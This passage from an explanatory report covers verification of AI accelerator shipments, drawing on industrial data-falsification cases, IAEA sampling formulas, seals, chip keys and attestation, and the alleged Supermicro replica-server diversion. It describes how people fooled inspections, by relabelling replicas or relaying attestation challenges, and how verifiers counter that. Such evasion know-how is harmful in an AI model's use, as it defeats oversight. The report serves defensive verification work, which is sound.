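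The passage of time also limited what anyone could establish. De Clercq reported for Reuters that the outside auditor Apave could not reach an overall conclusion about the forge's activities before 2010. Meanwhile, Areva was reviewing 6,000 manufacturing files from 1965 to 2013, and the Paris prosecutor had opened an investigation.

### Altered data at Kobe Steel

Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals company, found its own falsified data after a smaller firm in its group turned out, in June 2016, to have broken Japan's law on industrial standards. According to Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017), its steel business then began comparing the test reports it issued with the raw test data. In 2017 the company extended the comparison to the whole group, for everything shipped between September 2016 and August 2017. Staff also compared customers' specifications with the instructions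 given to the testers. By the end of August the aluminium and copper business had found improper handling of test data.

Kobe Steel admitted in October 2017 that it had falsified data on its products. The products affected in a single year included 19,300 tonnes of aluminium sheets and poles and 19,400 aluminium components, which had gone to 525 customers, according to The Economist's *Kobe Steel admits falsifying data on 20,000 tonnes of metal*. Kobe Steel (2018) later confirmed that some staff had altered results to match the specification, while others had invented results for products nobody had measured. At seven of the group's aluminium and copper operations in Japan, the practice had continued for more than five years and had involved several departments or instructions from supervisors.

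The internal check that failed was each plant's quality assurance section, which was supposed to be independent of production and inspection but at the affected sites belonged to the same department as quality control. People could move between manufacturing and quality jobs, and some supervisors had once falsified data themselves. Depending on the factory, quality assurance or manufacturing staff could change results already in the computer system. The head office didn't audit product quality until 2017. Two executives knew about the falsification from their earlier work at the plants and did not report it.

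One cause was a rule meant to improve quality. Some plants set internal standards stricter than their customers' so that staff would notice a problem before a customer did, and refused to ship anything that fell short. As customers tightened their specifications, some products could no longer meet the internal standards, and employees began to falsify results instead of asking for a realistic standard.

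Staff at one aluminium plant interfered with Kobe Steel's self-inspection, and the company handed the investigation to a committee of outside lawyers. The committee uncovered further cases affecting 163 customers. Of those customers, 88 had bought from a single copper-tube subsidiary, where the self-inspection had counted 23.

### Why the checks failed

In all three countries, the outsiders who should have caught the problem were mostly checking documents. A forged certificate will satisfy a procedure that requires only a certificate showing a pass, and the ITAAC that require only a report have the same weakness. The problems were instead discovered through an informant for the Korean cables, an anomaly in the steel at Flamanville, and a comparison with raw data at Kobe Steel.

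The testers at Creusot and Kobe Steel also depended on the companies whose goods they tested, because they were employees. A commercial laboratory has a similar problem, because a client who dislikes its results can go elsewhere. This dependence matters even without bribery, since a failed test delays a delivery immediately, while the harm from a lenient result is uncertain and usually falls on someone else. Kobe Steel blamed a culture that put production volume and delivery dates first. Buyers can add to the pressure. The IAEA warns that sending staff to hurry a late order may encourage the supplier to cut corners, or even increase the risk of fraud.

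The products also did not reveal the deception by breaking. Engineers specify more strength than a part normally needs, so a part slightly below specification can work for decades. Some Kobe Steel employees treated the absence of complaints as proof that the products were good enough. The Korean control cables might have worked for years and then failed in the accident they were designed to withstand.

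Most of the irregularities at Kobe Steel turned out to be harmless, which can be an argument for tolerating some reliance on the maker. By March 2018, the company counted the safety checks as complete for 520 of its first 525 customers. But some of that reassurance came from the company itself. An earlier count of 474 customers, in Lincoln Daily News' *Kobe Steel blames data scandal on focus on profit, lack of controls*, included customers whose products Kobe Steel had deemed safe. The argument also applies only to safety margins. If the claim is that a product stays below a legal limit, a product slightly over it is a violation even if it works perfectly.

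In each case, the first count was too low. South Korea initially found about 60 forged certificates and eventually more than 2,000 forged documents. Areva's first review missed most of the forge's history, and Kobe Steel's first review missed 163 customers. A verifier who finds one false record should therefore be wary of letting the manufacturer decide how far back to look.

### The remedies and their results

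In September 2017, ASN ordered EDF to review the files for all the parts forged at Creusot in each operating reactor. According to ASN, EDF had to submit each review at least two months before restarting the reactor after its next refuelling. This gave EDF a financial reason to finish on time, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

The reviews were thorough. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the first 12 files, covering 309 components, produced 471 anomaly reports and 130 non-conformance reports. Framatome, formerly Areva's reactor business, analysed 1,925 manufacturing records for the French plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Review of Le Creusot records passes milestone*. The review of forged parts ended in 2018, and ASN found no new deviation that was harmful to safety and needed correction before a restart. Cast parts were still under review.

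ASN also told Framatome to find out why nobody had detected the irregularities, and EDF to explain why its monitoring of Framatome had failed. By the end of January 2018, ASN was satisfied enough with the forge's improvements to let it resume manufacturing. That year ASN also adopted a plan for preventing and detecting fraud across the industry.

South Korea replaced the cables, and the regulator then cleared three reactors to restart, as World Nuclear News' *Korean reactors cleared for restart* reports. Replacing the cables meant that no one had to trust their old records, but it does not prevent another false certificate.

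Kobe Steel's remedies dealt more directly with how people falsify data. The company planned to record test results automatically and to stop leaving data entry to one person wherever possible. It replaced its double shipping standard with a single one and promised to check its production capability before accepting an order. A committee of outside experts supervised the reforms and gave its final opinion in March 2019, according to Kobe Steel's *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion* (2019).

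There is stronger evidence that these measures resolved old problems than that they prevented new ones. The French reviews show that EDF and Framatome could work through decades of files and that the worst cases were few, but not how often staff would falsify a result today. A fall in reported cases would not prove that falsification had become less common, because some of it may go undetected.

The measures at Kobe Steel all left testing to the manufacturer. A verifier could go further by choosing the laboratory, paying it from a common fund and receiving the results directly from it. Direct delivery would have stopped the Korean suppliers who fabricated certificates in the names of recognised organisations, but it does not protect against a dishonest laboratory and is of little use for tests that only the factory can perform.

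For those tests, a verifier can pick test reports without warning and check them against the raw measurements, the same comparison that exposed Kobe Steel. The contract has to give the verifier access to those measurements, and the instruments have to store them where the maker's managers cannot edit them. Even then, a maker could test a specially prepared sample and record a genuine result. To catch that, the verifier has to choose some of the finished units itself and retest them.

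## How many units to test, and how evidence from several stages adds up

A verifier that retests finished units itself has to decide how many to test. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of uranium. *Statistics applied to safeguards* explains that inspectors measure only part of an inventory because measurements are expensive, take a long time and disrupt the plant.

The number of units to test depends on what the verifier is worried about. A buyer of ordinary goods wants to keep the share of faulty units tolerably low, while an inspector who suspects cheating wants to find at least one altered unit whenever there are enough of them to matter. A sample sized for the buyer's purpose can be almost useless for the inspector's.

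### What a commercial sample lets through

A typical commercial plan consists of two numbers, *n* and *c*, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*. The buyer tests *n* random units from a *lot*, a batch accepted or rejected as a whole, and rejects the lot if more than *c* fail. The *producer's risk* is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot of acceptable quality, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one.

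European rules for instruments such as utility meters and taximeters limit both the risk of rejecting a good lot and the risk of accepting a bad one. In *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021) interpret these rules to mean that a lot with at most 1 per cent faulty instruments should pass at least 95 per cent of the time, and a lot with 7 per cent or more should pass at most 5 per cent of the time. For a very large lot, the smallest plan that meets both conditions tests 109 instruments and allows three failures. This plan rejects a lot with 1 per cent faulty instruments 2.43 per cent of the time.

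Suppose a buyer used this plan on a shipment of 10,000 AI accelerators, 100 of which (1 per cent) the maker had secretly altered. The shipment would pass more than 97 times out of 100. If the maker had altered only three, the shipment would always pass. As *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) points out, a lot with no more than *c* defective units satisfies any plan that allows *c* failures. Plans with a higher tolerance need even fewer tests. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) starts with 34 units from a lot of up to 10,000, because it is designed to reject lots that are at least 10 per cent defective.

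These plans suit honest producers, whose faults come from the production process and whose past quality is a fair guide to future quality. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. Inspectors test more when quality falls and may skip some lots when it stays high. A dishonest producer could exploit this by delivering perfect lots until inspections became rare.

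Some commercial sampling plans are stricter. *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) recommends plans built around the consumer's risk for isolated lots and for very serious defects. Nuclear safeguards are stricter still and allow no failures.

### The safeguards formula

Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA makes sure that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In its technical manual, the IAEA (1982) uses a *zero acceptance plan*, in which one defect in the sample counts as detection. The number of tests is approximately

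n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

where N is the number of units, d is the number of altered units, and β is the chance that the sample misses all of them. The detection probability is 1 − β.

If the inspector tests n of N units at random, the first altered unit goes untested with probability 1 − n/N. Given that, the second goes untested with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all d altered units. Replacing these slightly different denominators with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, and solving for n gives the formula. The approximation is very good. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three tests in any case relevant to safeguards.

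In one IAEA example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. A cheat would have to empty 75 of them to obtain 1,500 kg. The formula without the (d − 1)/2 correction gives 470 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one emptied container.

For the 10,000 accelerators, the full formula gives the figures in the third column below.

| Altered units | Share of shipment | Tests for 95% detection | Tests if each one catches an altered unit only half the time |
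|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 294 | about 590 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 | about 5,200 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | not achievable |

The number of tests depends mostly on the share of altered units and very little on the size of the shipment. If a shipment ten times as large also had 1 per cent altered, 298 tests would be enough. But if it still had 100 altered units, the verifier would need about 2,950 tests. The same number of altered chips is therefore harder to find in a country's whole stock than in one delivery.

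### When a test can miss an altered unit

The third column assumes that the test always recognises an altered unit. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how safeguards training distinguishes the chance of selecting an altered item from the chance of identifying it as altered. If a test identifies only half of the altered units it is used on, each altered unit goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.5 × n/N. With 100 altered units, n then has to be about 590 instead of 294.

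Even testing every unit isn't enough when few are altered. If one of 10,000 accelerators is altered, testing them all once finds it half the time. Repeating the test helps only if the misses are random, because the test will miss a hidden circuit it can't detect every time.

A cheat can also make each alteration too small for a quick test to detect, but must then alter more units to gain as much. In the IAEA's example, a quick test detects a shortfall of more than 20 per cent in a container. To avoid detection by that test, a cheat can take at most 4 kg from each container, so stealing 1,500 kg requires tampering with at least 375. With that many altered containers, 96 precise measurements are enough to find one. The inspector can therefore use the quick test on a large sample and the slower, precise one on a small sample. The same approach should work for a limit on chip performance, provided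 that the benefit of cheating grows with how far each chip exceeds the limit.

### Who draws the sample, from what list, and when

The formula assumes that every unit has the same chance of selection. If the maker picks the units, it can pick good ones, and the detection probability falls to zero whatever the sample size. Taking units from the nearest crate is little better, because the maker can decide which units go in that crate. The verifier should choose serial numbers at random and ask for those units.

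The maker may in turn suspect that the verifier's choice isn't random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a way to sample from a list its owner has already committed to, without either side having to trust a single party with the draw. Its calculations count an item as bad if the owner can't reveal it. Hardware inspectors need the same rule, because otherwise a maker could keep a unit from being inspected by claiming it had been scrapped.

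The list has to be complete. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) allows inspectors to check suspicious items more often, but every item that could be the hidden one must have some chance of inspection. If the maker leaves 200 accelerators off the list, even perfect tests of every listed unit will reveal nothing about them. The verifier needs other evidence that the list is complete, such as a comparison with the number of dies the foundry supplied or the amount of memory the maker bought.

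How the maker groups units into lots also matters. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) calls for lots of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The contractor must keep each lot intact, and its size must be settled before sampling. These rules help to stop a cheat from adding or removing units after the draw. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's usual formula assumes that all items in a group hold the same amount of material, which is rarely quite true. If a lot mixed strong and weak accelerators, a cheat could alter only the strong ones and would need to alter fewer units.

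A cheat may also spread a violation over several lots. The IAEA manual divides the fuel plant into seven groups of items and sets each group's sample size to detect the loss of the full 1,500 kg from that group. It then works through three ways of splitting the theft between groups. The chance of missing the loss in a single group is often large, but the chance of missing it in every group is the product of these chances, which is between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent. The sample sizes are almost the same when the manual treats the problem as a game in which the cheat chooses the split that is hardest to detect.

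For accelerators, a verifier could test 30 units from each of ten lots of 1,000. If the maker had altered 100 units in total, the verifier would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however the maker had distributed them. But a pass for one lot is weak evidence that the lot contains no altered units. If it contained ten, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 74 per cent of the time.

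The verifier should reveal its selection as late as possible, because a maker that knows in advance which units will be tested can build those honestly and alter the rest. The verifier had better wait until the maker has finished the lot and handed over the list, then announce the chosen serial numbers with an inspector already beside the crates. If later assembly will hide the property being tested, the verifier can announce its selection just before the units are closed. The inspector then has to keep the selected units in view until the test. The untested units also need protection, because the maker could alter them after the sample passes.

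### Adding up the stages

Staged verification produces several results for the same shipment. Suppose a verifier initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the maker altered the shipment, which then passes three checks: a comparison of test reports with raw data, a retest of sampled units at the factory, and a test of the running equipment on site. Assume that these checks have a 60, 50 and 70 per cent chance, respectively, of detecting an alteration and, for now, that honest shipments always pass.

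If 100 of 1,000 such shipments are altered and the checks are independent, each check catches its usual share of the altered shipments that earlier checks missed.

| Stage | Altered shipments left | Honest shipments left | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the records check (60%) | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| After the factory retest (50%) | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
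| After the site test (70%) | 6 | 900 | 0.7% |

In general, if the starting suspicion is π and the miss probabilities multiply to m, the suspicion after every check has passed is πm / (πm + 1 − π). Here m is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. The result depends heavily on π. A rival state that began with a 50 per cent suspicion would still have a 5.7 per cent suspicion after the same three checks had passed.

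Multiplying is only justified if a miss at one stage doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. Suppose all three checks rely on the speed that the chip's firmware reports. A cheat who rewrites the firmware well enough to fool the strongest check will also fool the other two, so the three together catch only the 70 of 100 altered shipments that the strongest would catch alone, and miss 30. The suspicion falls to 30/930, or about 3.2 per cent, which is nearly five times as high as with independent checks. A fourth check that reads the same firmware would not lower it.

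Most real schemes probably fall in between. Suppose that ten of the 100 altered shipments have an alteration that no stage can detect, while the three checks work independently on the other 90. About 15 altered shipments then pass, and the suspicion is 1.7 per cent. More checks of the same kind could not bring it below 10/910, or 1.1 per cent. At that point the verifier would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as opening a few units and inspecting the silicon.

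Two stages can also share a weakness if they test the same sample. If the factory and site inspectors each test a fresh random sample of 294 accelerators with a perfect test, they have a 99.75 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 altered units that were present throughout. If the site inspectors retest the factory's sample instead, the chance stays at 95 per cent, because the retest can't find altered units outside that sample. It may still detect damage or substitution in transit.

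Results from previous inspections may also justify testing fewer units, as they can under ISO's standard for two-stage sampling (ISO, 2022). As with supplier audits, this is reasonable only if the maker could not have falsified the earlier evidence.

### What false alarms do

Tests sometimes fail good units. *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) calls error-free measurement one of the "blind assumptions" of acceptance sampling. In its worked example, fewer lots pass when the plan allows for measurement errors.

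False alarms hardly change the chance that a shipment that passes every check has been altered. If each of the three independent checks wrongly fails 5 per cent of honest shipments, about 772 of the 900 honest shipments pass all three, along with the same six altered ones. The chance that a passing shipment has been altered is then 0.8 per cent instead of 0.7.

False alarms make a failure weaker evidence that the maker altered the shipment. Without them, any failure would prove it. With them, about 128 honest shipments and 94 altered ones fail at least one check, so only 42 per cent of the shipments that fail were altered. If 1 per cent of all shipments were altered, that share would fall to about 6 per cent.

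The problem is worse when one failed unit is enough to reject a whole shipment. If a test wrongly fails one good accelerator in 100, a sample of 294 will produce at least one false alarm in nearly 95 per cent of honest shipments. To keep that figure to 5 per cent, the test could wrongly fail only about one good unit in 5,700.

Allowing a few failures would reduce false alarms, but it would also let a cheat get a few altered units through. It is better to retest every failed unit with a second method. If that method also wrongly fails one good unit in 100, and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about 3 per cent of honest shipments will have a unit that fails both. But the second method must also be good at detecting alterations. If it missed half of them, the verifier would again need to test about 590 units instead of 294.

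A confirmed failure may still have an innocent cause, such as a mislabelled part. Stewart and Schneider's *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation* uses a statistical discrepancy as the signal for an investigation, which looks for evidence of diversion or concealment. Before testing begins, the verifier and the maker should agree on how such an investigation would run and who would hold the shipment during it.

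### Choosing d and β

The value of d should depend on how many altered items it would take to cause the harm. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a *significant quantity* of nuclear material, so it divides that quantity by the amount in each item to get d. For planning, the agency assumes that a cheat takes all the material from as few items as possible, according to *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*. This assumption is cautious because fewer altered items are harder to find.

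The smallest number of bad units that would matter, d, can differ between claims about the same accelerator. If the concern is extra computing power, one chip above the limit hardly matters, and analysts might set d at 100. If the concern is a hidden device that could shut down a whole cluster, d may be 1. Sampling then saves almost no testing, and the verifier has to test every unit or find another way to rule out the danger.

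For β, the verifier can weigh the cost of one more test against the harm it would prevent on average. Let c now stand for the cost of a test and H for the harm from a missed violation, with π again the starting suspicion. Another test lowers the chance of a miss by roughly β × d/N, so testing is worthwhile until

β ≈ cN / (πHd)

Suppose a test costs $500, the suspicion is 10 per cent, and missing 100 altered accelerators among 10,000 would do $10 million of harm. The formula gives a β of 5 per cent, which means 294 tests at a cost of $147,000. If the harm were $100 million, β would be 0.5 per cent and the verifier would need 514 tests, so a tenfold increase in harm less than doubles the cost of testing. Looking for smaller violations is more expensive, because halving d to 50 at the original β takes 581 tests.

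The verifier may also want to deter cheating. If a cheater gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, and β is the chance of going undetected, the cheater benefits on average only if βG is greater than (1 − β)L. With a β of 5 per cent, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the loss. A company that could lose its export licence may never stand to gain that much, but a state that could leave an agreement with little consequence might. More testing would then deter the state less than a heavier penalty would.

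## Keeping track of equipment in transit and finishing the checks on site

After a sample of accelerators passes inspection at the factory, the shipment may spend weeks on lorries, in airports and in other companies' warehouses. When it arrives, someone has to confirm that the machines are the same ones, in the same condition, and then do the checks that weren't possible at the factory.

### Labels, seals and features that are hard to copy

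A serial number on a label is the cheapest way to identify a machine. Honest people can use it to match the machine to its test certificate and notice mix-ups. It offers almost no protection against a cheat, who can print a new label or move a real one to another machine.

A *tamper-evident seal* helps show whether anyone opened a crate between the factory test and delivery. After the test, the inspector closes the crate with a numbered bolt, or with an adhesive strip that breaks up when peeled, and photographs the seal. The recipient compares the seal with the photograph, because checking only that a seal is present reveals very little. A match suggests that nobody opened the crate through the sealed side, but someone may have unscrewed the hinges or fitted a duplicate seal with the same number.

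A seal is much harder to duplicate if it includes a random pattern that even its maker can't reproduce. An inspector can paint glitter varnish over a screw and photograph how the flakes settle. Anyone who removes the screw has to break the varnish, and the flakes in a new coat will settle differently. Treaty inspectors have used more elaborate versions of this.

Silicon chips also have random patterns. When a memory cell powers up, tiny manufacturing variations push it towards 0 or 1, usually the same way each time. Engineers call a circuit that uses such variations a *physically unclonable function*. Suppose the factory records the power-up values of 256 cells on each chip. If the bits are independent, two different chips will disagree on about 128 of them, with a standard deviation of 8. If a tenth of the bits change between readings, two readings of the same chip will disagree on about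 26, with a standard deviation of about 5. A verifier who accepts up to 64 disagreements will almost never reject the right chip or accept the wrong one.

However, a cheat who has seen the 256 bits could program a substitute to send them. Chip designers therefore often keep the pattern inside the chip and use it to produce or protect a private key. In other designs, the factory writes the key into the chip permanently. Either way, the private key should never leave the chip. In a signed certificate, the manufacturer states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have keys of this kind.

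To check the chip, the verifier sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. The number changes every time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. This identity is harder to transfer than a label, which can be moved in a minute, because someone would have to move the chip itself or extract its key.

Verifiers still need a custody record when they use these methods. At each handover, the person giving up the crate and the person receiving it should both sign for its number, seal and condition, and note the place and time. If the record has a gap, the verifier can treat the factory results as evidence about the design and test a new sample of the delivered units.

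### A signed inventory of a server

A server contains parts from many companies, so identifying one chip doesn't show what else is in the case. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security specifications, has defined a *platform certificate*, which is a list of a machine's parts, signed by the manufacturer at the factory. NIST's guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022) demonstrates the use of these certificates on commercial laptops and servers.

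The process depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is usually on the main board. It works as follows:

1. The TPM's manufacturer gives it a unique key and issues a certificate for that key.
2. After assembling the server, the server maker runs software that records the manufacturer, model and serial number of parts such as the main board, processors, memory modules, drives and network cards.
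3. The server maker signs the list, together with a reference to the TPM's certificate. The reference ties the list to one physical machine.
4. The customer receives the platform certificate, either on the machine or separately.
5. When the server arrives, the customer checks the signatures on both certificates and confirms that the platform certificate refers to this TPM.
6. The customer's software encrypts a random secret that only the TPM's private key can recover. A correct answer shows that the TPM itself is responding, since someone with only a copy of its certificate could not answer.
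7. The software lists the parts again and compares the result with the factory's list.

If someone replaces a drive in transit, the new drive's serial number will not match the recorded one. An authorised repairer who replaces a part can sign a *delta certificate* that records the change, so the customer can tell a declared repair from an unexplained change.

The comparison relies on what the parts report about themselves, so a counterfeit memory module programmed with the original's serial number will pass. So will an added chip that never reports its presence, because it appears on neither list. The customer also needs to start the server from trusted software, since anyone who altered the machine could have altered the inventory program on its disk. The NIST guide shows that the method works with real products, but it doesn't measure how often the method would catch a skilled attacker.

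For an AI server, the verifier should make sure the factory's list includes the accelerators. It can then challenge each accelerator's own key as well as the TPM's. Otherwise someone could remove eight GPUs from the server, and its TPM would still pass the check.

### What attestation proves

An attestation adds firmware to identity. As a computer starts, each piece of software calculates a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The TPM combines each hash m with the current value R of an internal register:

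R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces run, changes the final value. The TPM signs that value together with the verifier's random number, and the verifier compares the signed value with the one expected for the approved software. Accelerators with their own keys can report their firmware in a similar way.

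If the keys are secure, a valid attestation proves that a particular chip responded recently and that it recorded particular firmware. It doesn't prove that the approved firmware is free of flaws, and it provides no information about machines that weren't sent an attestation request.

It also doesn't prove that the chip is in the box in front of the inspector. A fake server could pass the random number over the internet to a real server in another country and return that server's answer, with a valid signature. Checks based on signal delay can limit how far away the real server may be, and an inspector on site can disconnect the suspect machine from all networks before testing it.

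An owner with physical access to the hardware may be able to extract its keys. The TEE.fail attack, which academic researchers published in October 2025, recovered signing keys from Intel server processors by reading traffic on the memory bus with equipment that cost under $1,000. Accelerators keep their keys elsewhere and may be harder to attack, but a verifier who distrusts the owner should still combine attestation with physical inspection.

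### The Supermicro servers

A US criminal case involves a much simpler deception. On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Supermicro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account comes from the prosecutors. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no court has tried the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

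According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought servers for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro shipped many of them, assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

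The servers contained NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, which need a US licence for export to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how the scheme allegedly got past Supermicro's own controls. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during the audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

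The auditors still expected to see servers, so the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. One auditor allegedly never examined the replicas in person. According to the indictment, as reported by KEYT, he was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers.

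In December 2025, the US Department of Commerce visited to do its own post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked replicas at the warehouse and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers. They attached stickers to the replicas and their boxes, then repacked everything in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes the display as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether it deceived the officer.

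Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena. Liaw's lawyer said the company's response could produce documents important to the defence.

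Supermicro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and said it was cooperating with investigators. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### How to expose a replica

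Checking serial numbers on stickers would not have exposed the replicas, because the purpose of the alleged preparations was to move the stickers. Photographs would not have exposed them either. Switching the machines on would have, since they didn't work. For a stronger check, the inspector could have challenged the keys in the GPUs and compared the responses with the factory's records. That would also have caught a cheat who replaced the missing servers with older working ones.

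The table compares the replicas with a more ambitious fake that has a working computer inside and forwards each challenge to the real server.

| Check | Non-working replica with real labels | Working fake connected to the real server |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serial-number label | Passes | Passes |
| Compare a random-pattern seal on the case with the factory photograph | Fails | Fails |
| Open the case | Depends on the copy | Depends on the copy |
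| Switch the machine on | Fails | Passes |
| Challenge each GPU's key over the network | Fails | Passes |
| Challenge each GPU's key through the inspector's own cable, with all other links cut | Fails | Fails |

The last check relies on the fake having no hidden radio. Opening a few cases or testing the machines in a shielded room would help rule one out.

If every server in the warehouse were a replica, testing one would reveal the fraud. A more careful cheat might sell only a few of the real servers and leave the rest in place. If 200 of 2,000 servers were replicas, an inspector would need to test 29, chosen at random without replacement from the factory's list, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one replica.

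These tests take more preparation than reading labels. An air-cooled server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kW at full load, although starting it and reading its keys takes less power. The inspector would need a suitable power supply and time to unpack each machine. A liquid-cooled rack can't run in an ordinary warehouse, so its owner would have to take a tray to a test bench, or the inspector would have to wait until the rack was installed in a data centre. A verifier could reasonably set a deadline for installation, since leaving servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in boxes for months is suspicious.

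The alleged "friendly" auditor is a separate problem, because an auditor who doesn't visit the warehouse can approve a photograph of anything. To reduce that risk, the verifier's head office could generate the random numbers during the visit and check the signed answers itself. The auditor could then no longer invent a result, but could still let Company-1 forward the numbers to China. The office therefore also needs a second inspector, or live evidence from equipment Company-1 doesn't control, to show that the answers came from the machines in the warehouse.

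Service records are another source of evidence. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the company provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). If a large fleet of new servers never produced a repair request or a firmware download, the manufacturer could ask why. The lack of requests would prove little, however, because the owner may use another repairer or may not have installed the machines yet.

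### From the loading bay to acceptance

Work on site includes more than identity checks. It usually begins with a *receiving inspection*, in which staff compare the crates with the shipping list, check the seals and look for damage. Stickers that change colour after a hard knock or a steep tilt can show which crates need a closer look. The evidence package should reach the verifier by a separate route, because a thief who swapped a machine could also swap the papers in its crate.

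The *installation check* follows while cables, pipes and connectors are still easy to reach. Staff compare them with the approved drawings before anyone turns on the power. The site acceptance test then runs each piece of equipment in its final position, using the factory's procedure where possible so that the two results are comparable. An *integrated test* comes last and runs everything together, sometimes with deliberate failures. For example, a cooling pump and a power supply can each pass alone, yet the pump may fail to restart after the supply switches to a backup generator.

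For each item still open at the end of the checks, the verifier records the problem, the person responsible, the deadline and the test that will close it. A missing cable label can wait until after the equipment goes into use, but a leaking coolant pipe has to be fixed first. The supplier shouldn't close an item just by reporting a repair, since the repair may have introduced a new fault. The NRC requires every ITAAC criterion to be met before fuel loading, while commercial buyers often accept equipment with minor items open and hold back part of the payment.

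A verifier concerned about cheating needs a stricter rule and should leave an item unresolved only if it could not conceal a violation. An accelerator that doesn't respond may be a nuisance to a buyer, but an inspector can't tell from that alone whether it is a broken chip or a replica. The inspector should keep it under seal until a laboratory has opened it and identified the silicon. As in sampling, a unit that the owner can't present counts as a failure.

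### Commissioning a training cluster

Data-centre builders divide this work into numbered *commissioning levels*. Many firms use five, though the details differ. The right-hand column below shows a possible equivalent for a training cluster.

| Level | Power and cooling equipment | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test at the factory | Test servers and racks at the maker's works |
| 2 | Inspect on delivery and after installation | Check seals and keys, then cables and coolant connections |
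| 3 | Start each item for the first time | Power up each rack; check for leaks, faults and wrong firmware |
| 4 | Test each system under load | Run each rack at full load and test every network link |
| 5 | Test all systems together, including power failures | Run one training job on the whole cluster |

The levels were designed for the building rather than the computers. Builders often run the level 5 test with *load banks*, large heaters that imitate the servers' demand for power and cooling. A data centre can therefore pass level 5 before it contains any accelerators, so a verifier should ask what supplied the load.

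Server makers have another numbering system that is easily confused with the first. L10 usually means a complete, tested server, L11 an assembled and tested rack, and L12 several racks tested as a cluster. Before a liquid-cooled rack leaves the factory, the maker can pressurise the cooling system to check for leaks, update the firmware, test the links between GPUs and run the rack at full load for hours or days. This full-load run, called a *burn-in*, is meant to make weak parts fail before delivery.

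On site, the supplier should repeat the leak test before adding coolant, because vibration in transit can loosen a joint. Each rack then needs a shorter burn-in, and the links between GPUs need testing again. A cluster test at the factory can reveal faulty switches and software early, but it can't replace the test on site, where the cables and the supply of power and cooling water are different.

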